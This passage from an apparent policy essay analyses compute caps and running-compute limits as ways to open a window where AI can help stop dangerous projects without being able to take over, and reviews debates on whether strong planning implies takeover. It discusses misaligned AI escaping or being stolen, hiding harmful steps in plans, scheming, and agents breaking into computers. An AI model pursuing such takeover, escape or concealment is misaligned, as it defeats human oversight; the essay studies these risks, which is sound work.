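| Tokens per second | 24,000 | 150 million |
| Copies at 10 tokens per second | 2,400 | 15 million |
| Runs of 50 million tokens per day | about 41 | about 260,000 |

All of these are upper bounds. A chip has to store the text each copy is working on, and it often waits for data from memory, so a real cluster would run fewer copies. A developer can also trade copies for speed. The 16 chips might run 240 copies at 100 tokens per second instead of 2,400 at 10. They could not run one copy at 24,000, because a model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Adding chips can therefore increase the number of copies almost without limit, but it can't speed up a single chain of reasoning in the same way. At 10 tokens per second, a chain a billion tokens long would take more than three years.

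Running 2,400 copies is not equivalent to having 2,400 employees. If a run of 50 million tokens completes a 14-hour task four times in five, as AISI's estimate suggests, then 41 runs a day do the work of about 60 people working eight-hour days. The 100,000 chips would do the work of about 360,000 people. These estimates may be too low, since many runs finish before they reach the token budget and some of the tokens come from stored text that takes little compute to reuse. But they are probably much too high for work whose success is hard to check.

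A fixed set of chips can also run more copies as models become smaller. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. If operations per token fell at the same rate, the same chips could run twice as many copies after 15 months and four times as many after 30 months.

### Moving the thresholds

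A limit on running compute makes any given model less capable, whoever is using it. It therefore raises both the pivotal threshold and the takeover threshold, because the trained model has to be better before it can carry out either task. Whether the limit also widens a usable window depends on which task it hinders more.

In the earlier example, a good human expert scored 100, the pivotal threshold was 140 and the takeover threshold was 160. Suppose these scores are for models running on a standard compute budget, and a limit cuts that budget to a tenth. If a takeover depends heavily on having many fast copies and the pivotal act does not, the pivotal threshold might rise to 150 and the takeover threshold to 185, widening the usable window from 20 points to 35. If instead the pivotal act depends on the copies, the pivotal threshold might rise to 190 and the takeover threshold to 180, and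 the window would disappear.

Ngo's two kinds of act differ in this way. Monitoring every AI project in the world means looking at a vast amount of data every day, so it needs many copies, though they can be fairly slow. A breakthrough in alignment research might need only a few copies that think for a long time. People can do part of the work in either case, whereas a misaligned AI that runs short of copies has to recruit people or do without. A limit on speed would probably hinder a takeover more than it would hinder research, because an AI that people are trying to shut down has to act before they respond, while a researcher can usually wait.

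A developer could use this difference by allowing long thought while restricting speed and the number of copies. For example, it might use 16 chips to run twenty copies on a hard research problem and keep its other chips switched off. This seems safer than running millions of copies on everything, but a misaligned AI would also need long thought to find a good plan for taking over.

The limit also has to bind the AI that might attempt a takeover. If one company restricts only its own system, the restriction lasts until the system escapes or somebody steals it. An escaped copy could run on other people's chips, since AIs can already break into computers, as OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company would also have made its own pivotal act harder, while its rivals would still have all their compute. So a limit that only careful developers observe may raise the pivotal threshold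 more than the takeover threshold, the opposite of what they want.

A limit that applied to everyone, by law or treaty, would leave fewer large clusters for an escaped AI to steal, but it would also weaken any friendly AIs helping to defend against that AI. In Jones's experiments, a Hex player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two games in three. He noted that the same would happen if each player drew a number of random strategies in proportion to its compute and the player with the best one won. In a contest like that, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' compute, so halving both leaves the odds unchanged. The limit would help people mainly because they could still think at their usual speed while the AIs on both sides had less compute. This advantage depends on people doing much of the defending, and would be small if they had handed the job to AIs.

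### When one insight is enough

Extra copies help most with work that can be divided. Some advances, perhaps including a breakthrough in alignment, depend instead on a single idea that nobody has had yet. A hundred copies of the same model may all miss that idea, and one copy may never think of it even with plenty of time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which two AI agents worked for days on open research questions. One tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours and found that none worked. It had 110 hours left but never looked for a new approach. The other declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own AI reviewer had just rejected the paper again. Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. More running compute would not have helped either agent unless something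 had made it use that compute.

Better training may well fix this, because agents could learn to persist or to start again from the beginning. But the improvement would then come from training rather than from more running compute, as it did in AISI's long simulation, where the oldest model in the comparison by McFadyen and colleagues reached a low plateau even with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, while Mythos Preview could finish the task. When a model can't come up with the necessary idea, a larger budget mostly produces more failed attempts. A model capable of the idea could get more than two billion tokens a day from even 16 chips, so a limit loose enough to allow ordinary business use would hardly constrain it.

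Jones looked for a spike in Hex performance at some level of compute, which he thought might be a sign of a key idea, but he found only smooth improvement. That gives some reason to expect gradual change elsewhere, though he cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules. An average over many games or tasks can also rise smoothly even if each success depends on a sudden idea.

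A limit on running compute is worthwhile if the pivotal act needs one insight and a takeover needs a great deal of labour. People could get the insight from a few slow copies of the AI and carry out the act themselves, while a misaligned AI would lack the workers it needed. But the DNA attack described in *AGI Ruin* needs hardly any workers, and a system able to design it could do so on a small cluster. A limit on running compute would do little to stop that attack, so people would have to prevent anyone from training such a system.

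## How caps on training compute move the window, and how long they hold

People who want to prevent that training usually propose a cap on training compute, which governments would enforce by tracking AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose compute because inspectors can count chips and operations, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

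In the earlier example, the pivotal threshold is 140 and the takeover threshold is 160. A cap that keeps every new system below 130 prevents both a takeover by any of them and a pivotal act that needs an AI. A government that wanted to let systems reach 150 and stop there would have to know both thresholds and the score that a given amount of compute will produce. Nobody knows any of these, so Scher and colleagues want a cap well below the level at which they expect danger.

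A cap also reduces what a pivotal act has to achieve. Without one, the act must stop every project, including well-funded ones close to building something dangerous. If most countries enforce a cap, the act only has to stop the projects that cheat, and an AI that is good at finding hidden data centres might be enough. Suppose this lowers the pivotal threshold from 140 to 120 and leaves the takeover threshold at 160. If the cap holds systems below 130, those above 120 could then help with the act, though governments would already be stopping most dangerous projects by enforcing the cap.

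### The job of the GPU example

A cap that governments enforced everywhere would achieve part of what burning all GPUs would, because nobody could train a dangerous model, and it would leave the chips available for other uses. It would have much the same result as a pivotal act for as long as it held, though it would not strictly be one, since people could impose it without an AI.

Yudkowsky argued that if people could stop all dangerous projects without an AI, they could do it today. Scher and colleagues think this is technically possible. In November 2025 they believed their proposed agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it then, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist. It still doesn't, and the accord of September 2026 is only voluntary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) made a similar proposal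 two years before MIRI's draft.

The difficulty is getting people to agree on a cap, and a smarter AI may not help much with that. If the United States and China were willing to enforce one, there would be much less need to find an AI that is strong enough for a pivotal act but too weak to take over. Without their willingness, a cap would be about as hard to achieve as a pivotal act like burning the GPUs.

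The United States and China would both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if both stopped but let everyone else continue, they might gain a couple of years. Under the draft, they run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto, and they press other states to join by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions.

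### What each proposal limits

MIRI's draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, has to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. This hardware limit is consistent with the limits on training runs, because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

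The ban is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because they expected that better methods would make models of a given size more capable before any agreement took effect.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre is more interested in using the chips themselves for enforcement. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) points out that phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software. AI chips could have similar features that prove their location, let them connect only to chips on an approved list, limit their speed, and stop them after a set number of operations unless a regulator renewed their licence. Scher and colleagues would also like such features, but they expect versions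 that can resist a competent state to take two to five years to develop, so their draft relies on inspectors at first.

*AI 2040* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organization Forethought, explains that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the amount of compute keep growing. In that respect, the deal is nearly the opposite of a compute cap.

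In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, the same group also proposed several measures that the United States could take by itself (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Under one, a company would have to use perhaps 70 per cent of its compute for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety work that it publishes, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else. Under another, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models available to imitate or steal would be less capable.

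In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies spend no more than 15 per cent of their compute on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve AI. They call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

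| Proposal | Limit | Enforcement | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22; more than 16 H100s only in declared facilities | Chip registers, inspectors, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the offending project | Prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Which chips may connect, how fast they run and how much they compute per licence | Security features in the chips, under national laws and international agreements | Prevent runaway progress to superintelligence |
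| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Software progress pauses from about 2030; compute keeps growing | Each side can destroy or switch off the other's data centres | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | As one option, at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety work | Outside auditors | Reduce existential risk by slowing US companies |
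| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | At most 15 per cent of compute for improving capabilities | Regular disclosures, which an independent auditor checks | Gain about a year to prepare a lasting policy |

If a cap limits the share of compute that a company can use to improve capabilities, the compute available for this research still grows as the company buys more chips. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company initially uses 64 per cent of its compute for this research, and the cap would cut that compute to less than a quarter of its former level. But estimates of spending and chip prices by Genewein and colleagues imply that compute grows about 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, the company would regain its original research compute after about 13 months. This is close to the delay that Larsen and Dean expect, although a delay in compute need not produce an equal delay in capability.

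### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap of 10^24 FLOP doesn't loosen as companies get richer, but it erodes as algorithmic efficiency rises. Better methods let developers get the same capability from less compute. Eventually they can train a dangerous system without exceeding the cap. The time this takes is

years = log10(dangerous compute ÷ cap) ÷ log10(yearly efficiency gain).

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^28 FLOP with present methods, 10,000 times the cap in MIRI's draft. If efficiency triples every year, the cap holds for about 8.4 years. The table gives the result for other gaps and rates.

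| Yearly efficiency gain | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 1,000 times | Gap of 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

Nobody knows the size of the gap. The figure of 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times the training compute of the largest models of 2025, is an assumption. If the true figure were 10^26, a cap expected to hold for eight years would hold for only four.

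The evidence for the rate is better. The threefold figure in MIRI's draft comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated about 3.5-fold. For image recognition, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or about 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, a cap would hold for seven to ten years if the gap is 10,000-fold.

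But they are averages, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The table's rates of 6 and 60 are assumptions about faster progress. At the historical rate, efficiency takes about 3.7 years to rise sixtyfold, so the fastest case means AI research moves about 3.7 times as fast as it used to. That would be a modest speed-up if AIs took over most of the research.

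Governments could keep lowering the cap to compensate. If they cut it to a third of its level every year, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to check ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

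They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They recognize that banning research is normally a bad idea, but their plan to hold back superintelligence for decades cannot work without it. With a 10,000-fold gap, the cap would last about 23 years if the ban limited efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, and about 50 years if it limited them to 1.2-fold. The draft tries to make the ban enforceable by focusing on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an official list. Even with these measures, research would be much easier to hide than a data centre.

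### The ideas a cap would have stopped

A cap might slow research even without a ban, because researchers need compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 innovations used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute its inventors reported using and noted how powerful their hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have exceeded various caps.

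About half of the innovations would have been possible under either a cap on total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a cap on hardware at eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no total compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once, because their inventors had to show that they worked across many chips.

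A cap on large training runs would have done little to prevent the development of the transformer. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. That is less than 0.5% of the threshold at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Barnett also co-wrote the draft, and his results help to explain why it doesn't rely on compute limits alone.

His count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed which ideas still worked in larger models, so a cap might have stopped more than half of the innovations. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully and looked for ideas that took less compute to test. He also counts all innovations equally, so the count doesn't establish whether the half that needed little compute produced half of the progress. The count covers only the first stage of training, and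 much of the recent improvement in reasoning came from later stages.

Research may also require more compute over time. Among innovations that used significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and a strict cap would then hinder research much more than it would have in the past.

### Does AI-driven research need more compute?

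When AIs do most of the research, a company may have a practically unlimited supply of researchers but only so many chips. Some people expect most experiments to wait for chips. Others expect the AIs to avoid this by choosing better experiments, running them on smaller models and stopping them sooner.

How much extra AI labour speeds up research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. If AIs provide a hundred times as much labour and compute stays the same, research goes ten times as fast. But if every advance needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, the extra labour achieves almost nothing once the chips are fully occupied. It is hard to tell from past data which case is closer to the truth, because companies have usually added researchers and chips together.

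*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* supports the view that compute will be a bottleneck. In its model, better algorithms come partly from more compute, and halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI time horizons. Using OpenAI's own projection of its future compute, the model predicts that AIs able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The researchers describe their experimental evidence as limited. The model also assumes that the steady relationship between compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025 will continue, which may not happen if AIs replace human researchers.

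The AI Futures Project takes a position in between. According to Forethought, it estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken one year should take about five with a tenth of the compute.

If compute is a bottleneck for research, a cap lasts longer than the historical rates imply, because it slows the research that erodes it. A cap that halved the pace of efficiency gains would last twice as long, nearly 17 years instead of 8.4 in the main example. To slow research this way, a cap would have to limit the total compute researchers use. MIRI's thresholds apply to single training runs, so a laboratory could run thousands of small experiments without exceeding them, and only the separate research ban would stop it. Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap applies to all experiments combined, so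 it would be more likely to slow the discovery of better methods.

### Who reaches the dangerous level first

Rising efficiency changes who can build a dangerous system as well as when. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, because the cost of reaching it falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets everyone achieve more with the money they already spend, so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

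In this model, the companies that spend the most therefore discover dangerous abilities first. Governments can concentrate on these few companies, which have some time to warn others and build defences before the abilities spread.

A cap removes much of this advantage, because a rich company is not allowed to train a larger model than a moderately rich one. As methods improve, everyone who can afford a run at the limit approaches the dangerous level at about the same time. There may be no leader to give a warning, and dozens of groups may be able to cross the takeover threshold in the same year. A pivotal act that relied on one group being far ahead would then be too late.

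The inspectors in MIRI's draft would partly make up for the missing leader, since they would see the code and data for every legal run above 10^22 FLOP and could test the resulting models. If models of a fixed size became noticeably more capable, the inspectors could tighten the limits. This would work well against slow, steady improvement. If somebody suddenly made an advance on the scale of the transformer and didn't report it, the inspectors would have much less time to respond.

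### Existing models, hidden chips and secret projects

A cap on training can't remove models that already exist. Developers have publicly released many large models, and nobody can recall every copy. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models but forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, to stop anyone from turning an old model into a much better one. Owners could still improve an old model's performance by using more compute to run it.

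Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. That judgement is already dated, because a year later agents running on Claude outperformed experienced researchers at one kind of alignment work, and the same skills are useful for making AI more capable. If governments adopted the draft now, inspectors would probably have to monitor what people do with existing models as well as whether they train new ones. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring what people do with models much harder than monitoring training, which is their main reason for not wanting to wait.

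Governments would also have to find the chips that companies and states already own. The draft gives governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably not much harder. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and say that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They think monitoring new chips alone would not be enough, because a secret project needs only a certain number of chips, however many the rest of the world has.

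A secret project with 1,000 H100s, running as efficiently as the draft assumes, could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about twelve days. It would need about 320 years to reach 10^28 FLOP, so with present methods it would not be a threat if dangerous systems take as much compute as assumed earlier. But after five years in which efficiency tripled annually, the project could build the same dangerous system in about 16 months. If the research ban had held efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, it would still need more than 40 years. Secret projects are therefore a serious problem mainly if efficiency keeps improving, or if the dangerous level of compute is much lower than people think.

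A state that broke the agreement openly would be more dangerous than a small secret project, because it could seize the data centres on its own territory. MIRI's draft relies on other countries noticing and responding, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar threat of sabotage, but MIRI's draft adds a treaty that defines what counts as a provocation. Scher and colleagues concede that allowing chips to exist leaves little time to respond. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

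### When somebody lifts the cap

Suppose a cap holds AIs at 130 for five years while companies keep buying chips for permitted uses. If the cap then collapses, a company could put thousands of times more compute into its next model. The model's score might go from 130 to 170 in a single training run, past both thresholds. Even if there were a usable window between 140 and 160, nobody would have had an AI in that range.

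Forethought makes a similar objection to Plan A, in which compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, and the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the deal. By 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and what would have taken a year could take less than a day. Companies would also know about many improved methods that the deal had forbidden them to use, and a defector could adopt them all immediately.

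The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without the extra chips. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one is not much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips might cause one, so the objection also depends on the dispute about bottlenecks.

Plan A proposes making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take several days to discover a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The side that had been cheated would also have to destroy the other's data centres knowing that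 it would lose its own in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both sides might have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then could make up most of their economies. A leader who was unsure whether AI was so dangerous would be tempted to race instead.

Forethought leans towards holding back chips and allowing software to improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas destroying trillions of dollars' worth of data centres would be very hard. But better software can leak to secret projects, and software progress may produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer.

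AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a reason to expect a smaller jump after a pause. Impressive AI systems attract researchers, whose work leads to more impressive systems. A pause interrupts this cycle, leaving some chips unbought and some methods uninvented, so developers probably would not return at once to where they would have been without it. This argument applies to a cap that slows investment and research along with training, but much less to Plan A, which deliberately adds chips during the pause.

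A cap could also loosen gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that adjustable limits on research compute, together with a tax on the use of more capable models, are a better way to gain time at the critical levels of capability than a complete pause. If a pause begins before AIs are much use for safety research, it adds years in which they can't help much, and people may then rush through the levels where AI help would be most useful.

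Suppose crossing the usable window takes a thirtyfold increase in effective compute. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI would cross it in about a year and a half. If training compute stayed fixed and only efficiency improved, tripling each year, the crossing would take about three years. Governments could lengthen it further by tightening the cap as methods improved, and could stop training altogether if a test revealed something alarming. They would still need tests good enough to detect AI's entry into the window before AI had passed through it.

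## The objection that a strong search makes the window irrelevant

Even a perfect test cannot detect when AI enters the usable window if no such window exists. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that one does. He said that once a search is strong enough, the danger comes from the search itself, whatever kind of mind or machine carries it out. Search here means finding, among many possible plans or outputs, one that scores high by some criterion. A chess program searches for moves that lead to a win, and a drug company searches for molecules that kill a parasite without harming the patient.

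Used against the usable window, the objection runs as follows:

1. A pivotal act is very hard, or people would have carried one out already. Very few of the plans that anyone could write down would work.
2. So an AI that comes up with a working plan must be very good at searching through plans that affect the real world.
3. A takeover is another outcome in the same world, and a search that good could find a plan for it too.
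4. So any AI able to find a plan for a pivotal act can also find one for a takeover, and there is no usable window.

If this is right, compute caps can delay the arrival of such an AI, but they can't create a gap between the pivotal threshold and the takeover threshold.

Yudkowsky did not set the objection out in these steps. In his version, step 3 is only a claim about the AIs that people are likely to build first, in the short time he thinks they will have. It does not rule out some other kind of AI that could find the first plan but not the second.

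### The time machine and the Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky said he came to think of search this way while writing an unpublished story about time travel. In the story, history has to be consistent, so whatever happens after the traveller reaches the past must lead him to make the same trip. Nobody plans to kill the people who built the time machine, but they die because they would otherwise have stopped him from going, which would make history inconsistent.

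Yudkowsky described a simpler device, the Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The pump has no mind, only a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to "heads" and tosses a coin will see heads, because the pump undoes every history with tails. In his example, a person in a wheelchair has a mother who is trapped in a burning building. The person sets the pump to favour histories in which the mother ends up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. The pump also avoids histories in which its user presses a "Regret Button", so a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it.

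A pump that only mildly prefers some outcomes to others will mostly reach its goal in an ordinary way, but the more sharply it distinguishes between them, the more likely it is to reach the goal in a way that nobody would have considered. Suppose that, without the pump, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a firefighter carries the mother ten metres away and a 1 in 10,000 chance that an explosion throws her a hundred metres. If the pump resets time only when she stays inside, the firefighter remains a hundred times as likely as the explosion. If it instead resets 99.99 per cent of the histories in which she ends up ten metres away and only 90 per cent of those in which she ends up a hundred metres away, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the firefighter.

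Yudkowsky later told people to picture a "paperclip maximizer", a standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, as a broken time machine that produces whatever outputs lead to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any sufficiently good search for ways to get more paperclips will find it. He hoped this would stop people from imagining that a superintelligence would overlook an obvious plan, as a character in a story might.

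The picture helps show why a search can do harm without malice, but it is less useful for deciding what a real AI could find. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky explained that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, not about what AIs can or can't do. Even the pump breaks down if someone asks for an outcome that is too unlikely. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that a superintelligence would be far less powerful than a time machine, which could pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery.

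A time machine also gets its answer without doing the search. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time and memory a computation needs matter philosophically, not just practically. They matter here because a plan that exists but would take a billion years to find is no threat to anyone.

### A planner that only writes plans down

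Yudkowsky also responded to Ngo's suggestion of an AI that only writes plans by asking what criterion it would use to choose them. He said that if an AI designs microscopic machines, having a person read the DNA sequences and retype them into an email to a laboratory is not obviously safer than letting the AI send them itself.

Ngo compared this kind of planner to the visual cortex, which recognizes objects without having goals. Yudkowsky thought asking for such a planner was like asking for water that isn't wet. A plan is a route to an outcome, so anyone who follows a good plan steers the world towards that outcome, even if nothing inside the planner cares about it.

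Ngo then described a planner that takes an imaginary situation and a goal and returns a plan for reaching the goal. He distinguished between solving problems about outcomes and choosing one's own words to cause an outcome. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner was possible and might be noticeably less dangerous, but he worried that training on imaginary problems might produce something that cared about more than imaginary problems. He also worried that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers. Finally, he noted that somebody could give the planner the real world as its situation and connect its output to a machine that acts, which might take a single line of code.

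That line of code matters more to the usable window than Yudkowsky allowed. An AI that finds a takeover plan still has to get someone or something to carry it out. If it can only write, it has to hide the harmful steps in a plan that people accept. Whether it could do so depends on both the AI's ability to search and people's ability to check the plan.

Ngo wanted to make it harder to hide steps in a plan by letting through only its broad outline. He thought a plan might have one part that helps whoever carries it out and another that works against them, and that the helpful part could be much larger. Yudkowsky compared this to hoping to keep only the good part of a potion. Short plans leave less room for hidden steps, but people then have to work out the details, which may be what they needed the AI for.

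In notes added after the discussion, Soares explained why a good enough plan is alarming whoever wrote it. He imagined instructions for founding a company that make the reader rich almost every time. They would have to cover whatever competitors might do, perhaps with superhumanly good advice on finding a rival's psychological weak points. Plans that work despite obstacles include ways of getting back on course. Soares compared them to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and gets around mirrors. People who try to switch off an AI or change its goal are also obstacles, so the plan's author would have to make an exception for them, and that exception would conflict with everything else that makes the plan work.

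Soares suspected that Ngo accepted this but disagreed about whether the world needs such plans. He thought an AI like GPT-3 could produce only plans that contradicted themselves or ignored circumstances, and that those plans would neither save the world nor destroy it. But people can correct some of a plan's flaws as they carry it out. If inspectors check data centres for a year and adjust their methods every week, the AI that helps them doesn't need a plan that survives every obstacle. Soares would still count the people and the AI together as carrying out a powerful plan. However, the AI would lose half of that plan if the people stopped helping, which makes a large difference to the takeover threshold.

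### A random plan that works

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, gave a version of the objection that leaves out the AI. Suppose someone picks a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to come up. They know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing a way to copy human brains into fast-running software. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

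He argues that a plan to achieve something so hard usually has to produce knowledge and technology that would make many other dangerous things possible. The plan is more likely to succeed if it also involves gathering resources and removing possible threats. People need food, water, air and sunlight, which the plan could use for something else, and they might build a rival AI, so the plan could kill them without any hatred being involved. He accepts that some plans would succeed without killing anyone, but thinks they are a tiny minority. People expect otherwise because nearly all the impressive plans they have seen came from other people, whose values and ways of thinking are much like their own.

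Raymond Arnold's post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reaches a similar conclusion through a lightly fictionalized conversation with AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. They imagine asking an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth argues that pursuing goals and acquiring resources is a simple and effective way to achieve almost anything, so most plans that would work do both. Human values are complicated, so most of those plans acquire resources in ways that harm people.

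Arnold doubts that people reading the plans could always tell which ones to reject. They would also have to read a great many before they reached a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding about half of them reasonable, when there are so many possible plans that a good one is very hard to find. He thinks they also mistakenly locate the problem in the AI that makes the decisions, rather than in the difficulty of the search. Arnold noticed that the problem arises with an oracle as well as with an AI that develops harmful aims during training. Because these systems are so different, he suspected that it might also arise in others that nobody has thought of.

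In a comment on the post, Ngo kept the structure of the argument but replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument is plainly wrong about chess, and he was willing to suppose that it is right about taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer belongs with the dangerous tasks.

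One commenter guessed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Solving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and founding a billion-dollar company are both hard, but only founding the company involves dealing with the world at every step. Ngo asked why the danger should start with tasks like founding a company and not with tasks half or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the exact level but thought an AI able to outwit competitors in an established industry would not be far from realizing it could outwit people in general.

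Other commenters pointed out that even chess is dangerous if the optimizer is strong enough. To win, it might drug the grandmaster or blackmail him over an affair. Ngo agreed that an extremely capable AI could behave badly whatever its task, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each task. Chess programs beat every human player long before any program could have blackmailed one. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, but he thought an AI might be able to solve it before it could take over the world.

 

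This is a good reason to doubt step 3. The objection shows that some level of search is dangerous, but not that a pivotal act needs that level.

### What training changes

Bensinger's argument also depends on the plans a real AI would propose being similar to random ones. He claims that current methods are on course to produce systems that are more like a random choice among successful plans than like a civilization of brilliant people.

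Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They target a related argument, which Carlsmith had discussed, that training will probably produce a schemer because an AI could do well in training with a great many aims that would lead it to scheme and relatively few that would not. Both arguments rely on the inference that a kind of thing is likely because there are many possible examples of it.

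Belrose and Pope show that the same inference gives a false answer about ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. The network did well on problems it hadn't seen, even though almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 problems gives wrong answers to the rest. Someone counting those functions would have expected the network to memorize its examples and learn nothing about addition. Other researchers deliberately created networks that fitted their training examples but did little better than chance on new ones. These networks were often close to the ones that normal training finds, but normal training avoided them.

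In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to a creationist argument that proteins must have had a designer because hardly any of the possible chains of amino acids make a working protein. The count may be right, but evolution doesn't pick chains at random.

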